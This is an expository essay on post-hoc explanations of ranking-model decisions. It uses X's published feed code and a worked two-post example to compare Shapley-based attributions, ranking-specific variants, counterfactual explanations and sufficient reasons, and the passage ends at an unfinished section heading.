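# Explaining single decisions of large ranking models: what an unambiguous rationale could be

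## How a ranking model reaches one decision, and what could be ambiguous about its reasons

A ranking model is a computer model trained on data to score candidates so that a system can put them in order. The candidates may be posts for a social media feed, products on a shop's search page, job applicants or people who want a loan. A low position can deprive somebody of an audience or a mortgage, so people ask for the reason behind a particular result, and in some settings the law requires an institution to give it. The reasons given for one such decision are its *rationale*. Computer scientists have devised many ways of producing rationales, which differ over what counts as a reason.

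A single decision is difficult to explain partly because several programs usually run in sequence to produce what appears on the screen as one decision. The ranking model is only one of these programs.

### How X's feed picks its posts

The "For You" feed of the social network X is a convenient case because X has published much of its code on GitHub. It released versions in January, May and August 2026 and has kept changing the code since. In the notes to the May release, X (2026) described the stages that every feed request passes through.

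The system first fetches the user's recent history (what the user liked, answered or shared) and the list of accounts the user follows. It then gathers candidate posts from two sources. A store called Thunder supplies recent posts from followed accounts, and Phoenix, X's machine-learning component, searches by similarity for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. One neural network converts the user's history into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and a second network converts each post into a list of the same length. The search multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the largest totals.

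Filters now remove duplicates, posts that are too old, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted authors, among others. The ranking model never scores these posts, so if an author asks why one did not appear, the true answer does not involve the model.

The remaining posts go to the ranking model proper, a transformer, which is the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots. It takes in the user's history together with the candidate posts and estimates, for each post, how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, report it, and so on through a list of actions. A weighted sum turns the estimates into one number:

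$$s(u,a)=\sum_i w_i\,P_i(u,a)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $a$ the post, $P_i$ the predicted probability of action $i$, and $w_i$ a weight that X sets. The system applies some corrections, sorts the posts by the result and keeps the top ones. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, the system gathers a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 and shows 35. It keeps more than it shows because a last check for spam, violence and the like will remove some.

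The number of actions the model predicts varies by release and by who is counting. X's notes to the January release list 15, as do the May notes. For August, JOPR counted about sixty, including continuous quantities such as the seconds a user will spend looking at a post. The most recent count, for the code of early December, is 31. It comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model. JOPR and Mick may well have counted different things, and 31 is best treated as one reader's count of the current code.

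The weights became public in August. Antipov (2026) examined each one in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, and Mick's notes show which had changed by December.

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 (Antipov) | Weight in early December 2026 (Mick) |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
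| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has received. When the weights came out, many people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a comment to the code to correct this misreading. As Antipov relays it, a report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, and without a large weight such a rare event would have no influence on the score. For a viewer with a 10 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.01 percent chance of reporting it, the like term in August added 0.05 to the score and the report term subtracted about 0.023.

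The small drift in the table's weights is enough to reverse the order of two posts. Suppose the model gives one post a 20 percent chance of a like and no chance of a direct message, and gives another a 4 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of a direct message (invented probabilities, with all other terms zero). The second post scores higher with the August weights, 0.12 to 0.10, but the first scores higher with the December weights, about 0.14 to 0.13. The posts, the viewer and the predictions are the same in both cases, so a rationale for either result would have to give the date of the weights.

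### What the other posts contribute

The transformer computes its predictions using attention, which lets each element of the input draw on the others. X masks attention so that a candidate post can draw on the user's history but not on other candidates. A post's score therefore does not depend on which other posts are in the same batch, so X can store scores and reuse them. According to JOPR, a refresh within three minutes can reuse the same scored pool.

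Each post is scored in isolation only until the weighted sum is done. JOPR lists five adjustments that follow, and some of them depend on the neighbouring posts. The simplest lowers the scores of posts by authors who post a lot. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 percent, the third keeps 43.75 percent, and the share continues to fall towards a floor of 25 percent. Suppose an author's second post scores 0.80 and a post by somebody else scores 0.60. The adjustment cuts 0.80 to 0.50, which puts the other post ahead. No property of the second post explains this, because it would have stayed ahead if its author had posted nothing else that morning. A later step reorders the upper part of the list to keep similar posts apart, and the program that places advertisements can then move posts to keep the ads beside suitable content.

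The model's score for a post depends only on that post and the viewer, but the post's final position also depends on the other posts ranked with it.

### Features, and what X has not published

A *feature* is one piece of input information about a candidate, a user or a query, such as the age of an account or the presence of a link. Engineers used to choose features by hand, and X's older system had hundreds of them, according to helloai's *x just open sourced its algorithm*. In the May notes, X announced that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" and that the transformer now learns relevance from the user's engagement history. This matters for explanation because one can ask what an input called "account age" did, but the entries of an embedding have no everyday names. Anyone who wants to say "the post ranked low because of its link" must first decide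 what in the input corresponds to the word "link".

However, the claim applies only to the May release and to the prediction of relevance. The August code also has many hand-written rules around the network, including a factor of 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow and a boost that can lift a little-seen post to about fifteenth or sixteenth place.

Until August, the missing part was mainly the weights. Mintlify documented the earlier formula, which had names such as REPORT_WEIGHT in place of numbers because X had left out the module that contained them. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the January code a "redacted" version of the algorithm in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The August release addressed much of that complaint. Bell (2026) reported in *X is testing a tool that will let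 users see if their* that X still held back advertising code and material that could help people game the feed.

Smaller gaps have appeared since. In November X added labels for posts that fish for replies, and it says that predicted replies to a post with that label do not count towards its rank. Mick found nearly everything needed for this rule in the December code, except the final switch. He thinks the rule is probably live but cannot confirm it. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a labelled post's rank included predicted replies, one of the larger terms in the sum.

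Recomputing a single result requires the viewer's history and the trained parameters in use at that moment, as well as the code. Antipov writes that X supplied synthetic data and scaled-down configurations for use outside the company, which let a researcher run the system but not reproduce a particular past feed. An author in the trial of X's new transparency tool receives summary statistics on the labels that X attached to the account and its posts over the past month, but these fall short of explaining what happened to a single post.

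### A score, a pair or a list

According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said in August that the public should be able to answer questions such as "Why am I seeing this post?" for itself. That question can mean at least three things, and each has a different answer.

Someone may want to know why the post got its score, $s(u,a)$. This is a *pointwise* question because it concerns only one candidate.

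Or the person may want to know why the post stands above or below some other post. That is a *pairwise* question, and the thing to explain is the sign of a difference. Before the later adjustments, the difference for posts $a$ and $b$ is

$$s(u,a)-s(u,b)=\sum_i w_i\,\bigl[P_i(u,a)-P_i(u,b)\bigr].$$

An explanation of why one post ranks above the other can leave out what the two have in common. If both come from new accounts, and this lowers their scores by the same amount, it helps explain the scores but not the order.

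A *listwise* question is about why the list contains the posts it does, in the order it does. A feed of 35 posts contains 595 pairs, and correctly explaining the scores in every pair would still not fully explain the list, because the rules about repeated authors and similar posts apply to the list as a whole.

Most research on explaining models concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, and its results carry over to ranking within limits. A classifier reaches a yes or no by comparing a score with a threshold. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) consider a lender whose model predicts the probability $f(x)$ that applicant $x$ will default, and who refuses credit when $f(x)>\tau$ for some fixed number $\tau$. If the score of post B replaces $\tau$, "why is A below B?" has the same form as "why did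 the lender refuse credit?"

The substitution is safe as long as changing A leaves B's score the same. X's isolation of candidates guarantees this for the model's score, but not for the final position. When a post did not get into the feed at all, the threshold is roughly the score of the last post that did, which varies by viewer and by hour.

### Being true to the model and sounding right

Nobody can read a large network's reasons directly from its millions of parameters, so most rationales for its decisions come from a second procedure. A *post-hoc explanation* is a rationale computed this way after training, separately from the model's own calculation. The procedure might change parts of the input and measure how the score changes, or it might fit a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one case. Because the explanation is computed separately from the decision, it can be wrong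 about how the model reached that decision.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did with a particular input. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. An explanation can easily have one without the other. If X told a keen gardener that a post about roses appeared "because you like gardening", the gardener would believe it. But the post may have scored well because its author and the gardener follow each other and the model predicted a reply, in which case the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful. By JOPR's reading, X changed its code in August to raise the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20 for original posts between such mutual followers. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible, when it describes a regularity in the data that makes no sense to anybody.

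Faithfulness is the property that matters whenever people use an explanation as evidence. Shanklin and colleagues describe a clinician who checks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant signs, and a lender who could give an innocuous reason for a refusal that was really based on a protected characteristic such as race. A more plausible explanation would make the lender's case worse because it would better hide the real reason.

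### Four conditions

"Unambiguous rationale" is not an established term in this research. People who ask for one seem to want several things, and a rationale can satisfy some but not others, so it helps to consider them separately.

The question is fixed once someone has specified the decision and what it is being compared with. Specifying the decision means stating whose feed it concerns, on what date, under which weights, and whether it is a score, an order or a list. "Why is this post so low?" may mean low compared with one rival post, with the same author's post from yesterday, or with the score this post would have received without its link. Each comparison can have a different main reason.

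A rationale is unambiguous only if exactly one set of reasons correctly answers a given question about the decision. This condition can fail even for someone who has the model's full specification. If two facts lower an item's rank only in combination, it is not obvious whether to attribute the drop to the first, the second, both equally, or the combination.

**The answer is faithful.** Its reasons describe what the model did. If a company printed the same sentence under every result, its rationales would be uniform and in a way satisfy the previous condition, but they would be false.

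**The recipient can read it in only one way.** Suppose someone is told: "Your post ranked low because a user reported it." They may take this to mean that the post would have done well without the report, that the report weighed more than any other factor, or that a report is enough to make any post rank low. These are different claims about the model, and some may be true while others are false. Shanklin and colleagues point out a similar ambiguity in technical explanations. When a method picks out a set of features as the reason for a prediction, readers can take this to mean that the prediction depends on those features or that those features suffice to support it. They conclude that the purpose of the explanation has to determine which meaning is intended. The third condition therefore depends on the fourth, because nobody can check whether an explanation is accurate until it is clear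 what it means.

A rationale can meet all four conditions without being useful. For example, "A is below B because A's score is lower" answers a definite question, has no rival explanation at its own level, is true of the model and leaves little room for misreading. A useful rationale must also tell the recipient something about the post.

### Two posts

We can compare the different ideas of a rationale by applying them to the same small example, adapted from one that Shanklin and colleagues devised for credit. In their version, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's score for default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The feed version uses the same numbers as deductions.

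Post A has four features that count against it:

- L: it contains a link to an outside site.
- N: it comes from a new account.
- R: a user has reported it.
- D: its text nearly duplicates that of another post.

Write 1 for a feature that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The model's score for A is

$$s(A)=10-4\,(L\times N)-3R-2.5D.$$

The product $L\times N$ equals 1 only if both features are present, so a link from an old account does not lower the score, and neither does a new account that posts no link. Post A has all four features, so it scores $10-4-3-2.5=0.5$. A rival, post B, scores 4 regardless of any change to A. A therefore ranks below B by 3.5 points.

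This model is simple so that all of its weights and switches are visible. If two careful people still explain the same ranking differently, the reason cannot be that they don't know how the model works. The model is not a small version of X's formula, which subtracts no fixed amount for an actual report. Real models also have far more inputs, and nobody can write out what they do in one line. The person who wrote post A has seen the ranking and asks why A is below B.

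## The rationale as each feature's share of the result

Post A scores 0.5, and a post with none of its four features would score 10. One way to answer its author is to divide the 9.5-point difference among the link, the new account, the report and the near-duplicate text, and to name the feature with the largest share as the main reason. An *attribution* is a set of numbers representing each feature's share in a score or an ordering.

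Supporters of attribution argue that the division need not be arbitrary, because only one division satisfies a short list of fairness requirements. The method also works on any model, because it needs only the scores that the model returns for altered inputs. An outsider who can query a neural network can therefore compute the shares without knowing how the network works.

### Shapley's formula

The fairness requirements come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn a profit together should split it when some contribute more than others. For a ranking model, the features are the players and the score is the profit. Suppose the features join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the score when it joins. The credit depends on which features joined earlier, so Shapley averaged it over all possible orders:

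$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all $n$ features and $\phi_i$ is the share of feature $i$. The sum runs over every group $S$ of features that does not include $i$, including the empty group, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The *value function* $v$ gives the result when only the features in a group are present, so the square bracket is the change in the result when $i$ joins $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

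Shapley proved that no other formula meets all four of these requirements. The shares must add up to the difference between the result with all features and the result with none. Two features that always make the same difference must get the same share, and a feature that never makes any difference must get zero. If the result is the sum of two parts, a feature's share of the result must be the sum of its shares of the parts.

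In the example, the report lowers post A's score by 3 points whenever it is added, and the near-duplicate text lowers it by 2.5. The link lowers the score by 4 points if the new account has already been added, and otherwise has no effect. The new account comes before the link in half of the 24 orders, so the link lowers the score by 2 points on average, which is its share. The new account's share is also 2, by the same argument. The shares are R 3, D 2.5, L 2 and N 2, which add up to 9.5, and the report is the main reason for A's score.

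Four features form 16 groups, and each further feature doubles the number. A model with a hundred features has too many groups to try, so programs estimate the shares from a sample of them. The most popular program, SHAP, has a version called Kernel SHAP that fits a weighted linear formula to the model's outputs for the sampled groups. Such estimates can also help engineers choose features. *Cost-Aware Agentic Feature Optimization System for Fleet-Scale Ranking Models* (2026) describes a system that uses them to judge which features are worth having in a large production model. Those shares divide the model's reduction in error over many cases, so they don't explain why one particular post ranked low.

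### What it means to remove a feature

A ranking model cannot score a post if the account's age is missing. So to "remove" a feature, a program has to replace its value with the value from a reference input, called the *baseline*. The calculation above used a post from an old account as the baseline.

The baseline could instead be a post from a new account, with original text and no link or report. This post also scores 10, so there are still 9.5 points to divide. But the account is now new whether or not N has been added, so in every order the link lowers the score by 4 points and adding N changes nothing. The shares become L 4, R 3, D 2.5 and N 0, and the link becomes the main reason.

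Both baselines are reasonable. Someone who suspects the platform of holding back newcomers would compare A with a post from an old account, whereas an author who cannot make the account any older may prefer a comparison with other new accounts. Many programs avoid choosing a single baseline by averaging over a sample of real inputs, but then the shares depend on the sample. If a proportion $p$ of the reference posts come from new accounts, and none has any of the other three features, the link's share is $2+2p$. This is larger than the report's share when more than half of the reference posts come from new accounts.

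### Five choices behind the numbers

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) classifies attribution methods by five choices, one of which is the baseline. Every method involves at least one of these choices, but not necessarily all five.

The first is the value function, which defines what the absence of a feature means. A program can replace absent features with the values of one reference input, average over many reference inputs, or average only over inputs that share the features still present. The two averages agree only if the features are statistically independent. Suppose every post with a link in the platform's data comes from a new account. The restricted average then counts the 4-point deduction as soon as L is present. The unrestricted average combines A's link with old accounts, a combination that never occurs in the data.

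The next choice is the reference, or baseline, and some methods also need a path from it to the input. Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, moves gradually from the baseline to the actual input and adds up each feature's effect on the output along the way. If L and N rise together from 0 to 1, each gets 2 of the 4 points they jointly take off the score. If N rises first and L follows, L gets all 4, although both paths have the same start and end.

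LIME, another widely used method, scores altered copies of the input with the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients serve as the attribution, and they depend on the chosen perturbation distribution, which is the rule for generating the copies. If the copies of post A keep or drop each feature with equal probability, the coefficients match the first set of Shapley shares, with 3 points for the report and 2 each for the link and the new account. If the copies keep each feature with a probability of 90 percent, they stay closer to A, and the link and the new account become the joint main reasons with 3.6 points each. The coefficients then add up to 12.7 points, more than A lost.

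The fifth choice is a conservation rule, which matters for methods that pass the output backwards through a network, layer by layer, to the inputs. The rule sets the total each layer must preserve and how a unit splits its amount among the units that feed it. A network that multiplied L by N in a single unit would need such a rule to divide the 4 points between them.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report theirs. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the choice of baseline can also change which method scores best on common tests of faithfulness. Retraining the model can change the attributions too, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

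### From one score to a ranking

Post A's author asked why it ranks below B, and a feature can account for much of A's score without doing much to put A below B. Researchers have adapted both LIME and Shapley values to explain rankings, mostly for search engines.

*Rank-LIME* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) explains a whole list of search results with one weight per word. It changes how often words occur in the query and the documents, while preserving the tendency of some words to appear together, and has the ranking model reorder each altered set. It then fits a linear formula whose ordering is as close as possible to the model's. The usual fitting procedures don't suit an ordering, because it changes in jumps, so the method measures closeness with smooth approximations.

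To test the weights, Chowdhury and colleagues used them to rebuild the original order and compared the two orders by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of items has the same order in both lists and −1 if every pair is reversed. On 50 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of Bing searches, the rebuilt order reached 0.61 for a traditional word-matching ranker and 0.47 for a neural ranker based on BERT. The best earlier method reached 0.56 and 0.42. These scores suggest that a linear formula with a handful of words recovers a fair part of a neural ranking, though far from all of it.

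*RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) applies Shapley's formula to the list. It replaces a feature's value with the same baseline value in all candidates at once. If every job applicant has the same university, for example, the university can no longer separate them directly. The formula then divides among the features a single number that measures how much of the original order survives, such as Kendall's tau. A user who cares only about the top ten or one applicant's position can choose a number that measures that instead.

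Heuss and colleagues show why this matters with an invented model for ranking job applicants. The model adds up skills, experience and grades, and multiplies the total by 0.1 if an applicant does not meet the job's requirements. In one test all the applicants met the requirements, so this feature could not affect their order. Ordinary SHAP, applied to each applicant's score, still gave the feature a high value because it had raised everybody's score, while RankingSHAP gave it a value close to zero. The model also penalised applicants from one university, and when one of these applicants was added to the list, only RankingSHAP raised the share given to the university feature.

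The same researchers ran a larger test on two standard collections of search data, with 46 and 136 features. They estimated the Shapley shares from a very large sample and checked how well methods that need less computation reproduced them. For the three most important features, RankingSHAP was off by an average of 0.1 places in the smaller collection and 0.7 in the larger one, compared with 1.2 and 13.2 for Rank-LIME. Because the estimated shares followed RankingSHAP's own definition of importance, the test shows that RankingSHAP approximates that definition well, but not that the definition is right.

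In *RankSHAP*, Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024) divide a different number among the features. They argue that this number should measure how well a list serves the person searching, so it should rise or stay the same when a document becomes more relevant or when a more relevant document moves up. They chose NDCG, the usual measure of search quality. It adds up the relevance of the documents, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides the total by the highest that any order could achieve.

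NDCG does not quite meet the first of these requirements. If the second document in a perfectly ordered list becomes more relevant than the first, the order is no longer perfect and NDCG falls. This does not affect the attribution, because relevance stays fixed while the program removes features.

Heuss and colleagues write that RankingSHAP meets Shapley's four requirements because it inherits them from SHAP, while Chowdhury and colleagues list it as failing all four. They seem to disagree about which number the requirements apply to. Shapley's theorem holds for any number that depends on which features are present, so RankingSHAP's shares divide Kendall's tau correctly. The shares do not add up to a difference in NDCG, which they were not designed to do.

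For their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues took 250 queries each from MS MARCO and a collection of news articles, and rebuilt each ranking from the seven most important words. They also showed 30 people sets of five passages with a bar chart of attributions, and asked them to rank the passages and guess the query. The table shows the results for the BERT ranker on MS MARCO. The first three columns of numbers are values of Kendall's tau, and the last is the similarity of the guessed query to the real one, rated from 0 to 1.

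| Method | Rebuilt order, 10 documents | Rebuilt order, 100 documents | Order chosen by people | Guessed query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| EXS (an earlier LIME-based method) | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Rank-LIME | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| RankSHAP | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

RankSHAP scores highest throughout, but two details weaken the comparison. The team ran Rank-LIME with settings that scored 0.41 in the 2022 paper, where the best settings scored 0.49. The text also reports a 19.1 percent lead for RankSHAP in the passage-ordering task, but the scores of 0.56 and 0.52 give a lead of about 8 percent. People who saw random weights still scored 0.23, presumably because they could guess a sensible order from the passages themselves.

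Both Shapley methods alter all the candidates together, which suits a question about the whole list. In *ShaRP*, Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2025) object that a loan applicant or a job seeker needs an explanation of one person's result. Their method changes one candidate's features and leaves the competitors as they are. It can divide the candidate's score, rank, or presence among the top few between those features.

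An item's score and its rank can have different main reasons. Pliatsika and colleagues explained why Texas A&M University ranked 34th among 189 American computer science departments, based on publications in four areas. Interdisciplinary research contributed most to its score, but computer systems research contributed most to its rank. Starting from the middle of the list, at 94.5, systems research moved the university up by 20.8 places, artificial intelligence by 19.5, interdisciplinary work by 18.7 and theory by 2. A gain in score changes a department's rank only when the department passes a competitor, and the competitors' scores are not evenly spaced.

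The same thing happens to post A. The result is 1 if A stands below B and 0 if it stands above, and A's four features are added one by one to the first baseline. A must lose more than 6 points to fall below B. The report and the near-duplicate text together lower its score by only 5.5, so A stays above B at least until both the link and the new account have been added. The link is the feature that moves A below B in 10 of the 24 orders, the new account in another 10, and the report and the near-duplicate text in 2 each.

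| What the shares divide | Baseline account | Link | New account | Report | Near-duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's lost points | old | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| A's lost points | new | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| A's place below B | old | 10/24 | 10/24 | 2/24 | 2/24 |
| A's place below B | new | 16/24 | 0 | 4/24 | 4/24 |

The report is the main reason for A's score in the first row but ties for last place in the third, even though both rows use the same model, the same post and Shapley's formula.

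To compare two candidates directly, ShaRP uses one as the baseline for the other, so it needs no neutral baseline. In the computer science ranking, Georgia Tech stood fifth and Stanford sixth. Georgia Tech had the lower figure in every area except systems, where it had 7.8 to Stanford's 5.4, and ShaRP gives systems research as the reason for its lead.

### What a share does not reveal about the model

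In the second row of the table, the new account has a share of zero, but post A's score would rise from 0.5 to 4.5 if it came from an old account and nothing else changed. An author who reads that the share is zero will probably conclude, wrongly, that the account's age made no difference.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this kind of inference can fail very badly. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the shares always add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baseline:

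$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the input and $\mu$ the baseline distribution. A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's share is the same as if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The theorem concerns what the model does when one feature moves by up to some distance $\delta$ from its present value while the others stay fixed. A user has two possible behaviours in mind, for instance that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, and must decide between them from the attribution alone. The result depends on two assumptions:

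- The feature can take a continuous range of values that extends beyond $\delta$ on both sides of its present value, and the baseline has some probability of falling inside that range but more than $\delta$ away.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. For each of the two behaviours, it contains every continuous function that behaves that way near the input and continues elsewhere in two linear pieces. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

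Under these conditions, every rule for deciding from the attribution obeys

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour when it is the true one, and sensitivity is the corresponding probability for the second behaviour. Each is measured on the model where it is lowest. Tossing a coin without looking at the model gives a specificity and sensitivity that add up to 1, and the attribution can't guarantee a higher sum, so it guarantees nothing better than guessing.

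For example, suppose a model's only feature is account age, and it gives a two-year-old account a score of 5 and the baseline, a ten-year-old account, a score of 8. Completeness then requires account age's share to be −3. Between those ages, the score might rise steadily, or it might drop to 4 at three years and then climb to 8. An extra year helps the author in the first case and hurts in the second, but the attribution is −3 in both. The attribution combines the model's behavior near the input with its behavior at the distant baseline.

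The theorem has limits. These methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. The theorem also doesn't apply to the gradient, which is the model's rate of change at the input, because the gradient is not a complete method. For very small changes, the gradient gives the right answer. The proof also assumes continuous features. Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to discrete features with more than a few values, but this excludes the yes-or-no features of post A, so the error about the new account is a separate example.

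Because the least favourable model may never arise in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. These results suggest that the problem the theorem describes also arises in practice, at least for these two questions.

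The better reply is that attribution has a different purpose. Shapley shares divide the difference between a result and a baseline, and the theorem does not show that they divide it incorrectly. Someone who asks which research areas account for Georgia Tech's lead over Stanford wants that kind of division.

The shares can mislead when people use them for something else. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's outcome. They recommend answering such questions by changing the input and running the model again. They calculate that, for a model whose output changes at a limited rate, about 20,000 runs can detect sensitivity to small changes in ten features with over 90 percent probability and no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so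 this method takes a great many runs for large inputs, but for post A it takes one.

### Which problem an attribution solves

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, think the trouble starts with how explanation methods are developed, before anyone reads their output carelessly. Researchers usually design an algorithm first and look for uses afterwards, so "the method defines the problem it solves". Unless they state the problem first, nobody can say whether the algorithm's answer is correct.

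Their main evidence concerns *suppressor variables*, which help a model to predict something although they carry no information about it on their own. Suppose a model estimates the ability of job applicants from their grades and from how strictly their universities mark. Strictness is unrelated to ability, but it lowers grades, so the best estimate adds the two numbers. An average applicant, with a grade of 5 from a university with a strictness of 1, gets an estimate of 6. Another applicant with the same grade from a university with a strictness of 2 gets an estimate of 7. Attribution assigns the whole extra point to strictness, even though strictness has nothing to do with ability.

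An auditor who saw a high share for the university might accuse the model of favouring certain universities when it is actually correcting the grades. In the experiments of Heuss and colleagues, the biased and unbiased models both use the university to put grades on a common scale, but the biased one also favours or penalises particular universities. A high share for the university could come from either model, so the auditor would have to look further to find out which.

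Haufe and colleagues propose that a feature should get a share only if it is statistically associated with the target the model predicts. They propose this as a minimum standard for methods that people use to check models, make discoveries or choose what to change in the world. They report that SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all fail it, although for Shapley values the result may depend on the value function. Using a simpler model does not help, since the model in the example above is already a plain sum.

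How much this matters depends on what the person asking wants to know. The strictness of the university did raise the applicant's score, so the attribution is true of the model. It misleads only if someone takes it as evidence about applicants, or about why the model uses the feature. Bilodeau's theorem is a more serious objection for someone who asks only about the model, because it concerns mistakes about the model's behaviour.

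The demand for a stated problem holds in either case. Haufe and colleagues propose asking the people concerned what they need to know, then turning each need into a formal problem, designing a method for it, and testing the method on artificial data for which the right answer is known. *Position* (2026), which makes a similar case, shows that researchers are far from this practice. Its survey of researchers drew 34 responses, which included 40 different explanation methods but no agreed definition of explanation.

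For post A, the formal problem could be to divide the 9.5-point difference between its score and that of an unremarkable post from an old account among A's four features, following Shapley's four requirements. Exactly one division meets them, and it gives the report the largest share. But the model scored A once, with all four features present, rather than adding them one at a time, and it took off 4 points for the link and the new account together. The even split of those 4 points comes from Shapley's requirement of equal treatment, and nothing in the model would justify that requirement to an author who doubts it.

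## The rationale as the facts that would change or guarantee the result

Post A's author can avoid the dispute over how to split the 4 points by asking what would have put A above B. Anyone with access to the model can answer this by running it. Without the link, A scores 4.5 and passes B, whether or not the author accepts Shapley's requirements. The author can also ask which facts about the post were enough to keep it below B, no matter what else had been true of it.

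In the first question, a reason is something that would have changed the result, and in the second it is something that guaranteed it. A complete answer to either question contains the answer to the other.

### The smallest change

A *counterfactual explanation* is a change to the input that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argues that people should receive such explanations for automated decisions. In its example, a lender turns down someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant doesn't need to understand the model to follow this, and the lender doesn't need to publish the model, because the explanation covers only how the decision depends on facts outside it.

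Many changes would lift A above B, including the removal of all four features at once. The informative ones have no unnecessary parts.

| Removed from post A | A's new score | Above B, which scores 4? |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate text | 3 | no |
| Report | 3.5 | no |
| Link | 4.5 | yes |
| New account | 4.5 | yes |
| Report and near-duplicate text | 6 | yes |

Every other successful change includes one of the three in the table. The report had the largest Shapley share of A's lost points, but A would still rank below B without the report.

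"Smallest" can mean having the fewest features, which excludes the last row, or that no part of the change would have worked alone, which includes it. The logical results below require the second meaning.

Numerical features such as income also require a measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues look for the altered input $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the original input, $y'$ the desired output and $d$ the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises missing the desired output and the second penalises moving far from the original. The program solves the problem repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ each time, until the output is close enough to $y'$.

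The answer depends heavily on $d$. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their score on the admission test (the LSAT) and their race. They then asked what would have given each student an average prediction. For one student with an above-average prediction, three distance measures gave three answers:

| Distance measure | Grade average | LSAT score |
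|---|---|---|
| (the student's real figures) | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Squared differences | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.7 | 32.4 |

The first measure produced an impossible grade average of −1.6 because grades vary over a much narrower range than test scores, so a large change in grades counted as small. Wachter and colleagues prefer the last measure, which tends to leave most features unchanged, but they say the right choice depends on the case.

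For both black students among the five examples, the nearest change included becoming white, which shows that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because a different counterfactual for the same person might change it.

### The smallest set of facts that settles the result

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines a *sufficient reason* as a minimal set of facts about the input that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. In its example, a college admits applicants who pass an entrance exam and also have a high grade average, work experience or an earlier application. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience. His exam pass and earlier application form one sufficient reason for admitting him, and his exam pass and work experience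 form another.

Post A also has two sufficient reasons, {L, N, R} and {L, N, D}. With the link, the new account and the report in place, A cannot score above 3, even if its text is original. With the link, the new account and the near-duplicate text in place, it cannot score above 3.5, even if nobody reports it. If any fact is removed from either set, A can rank above B.

The author can use this kind of reason to see which changes would not have helped. If L, N and R suffice for the result, rewriting the text alone would not have changed it.

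### Why each list determines the other

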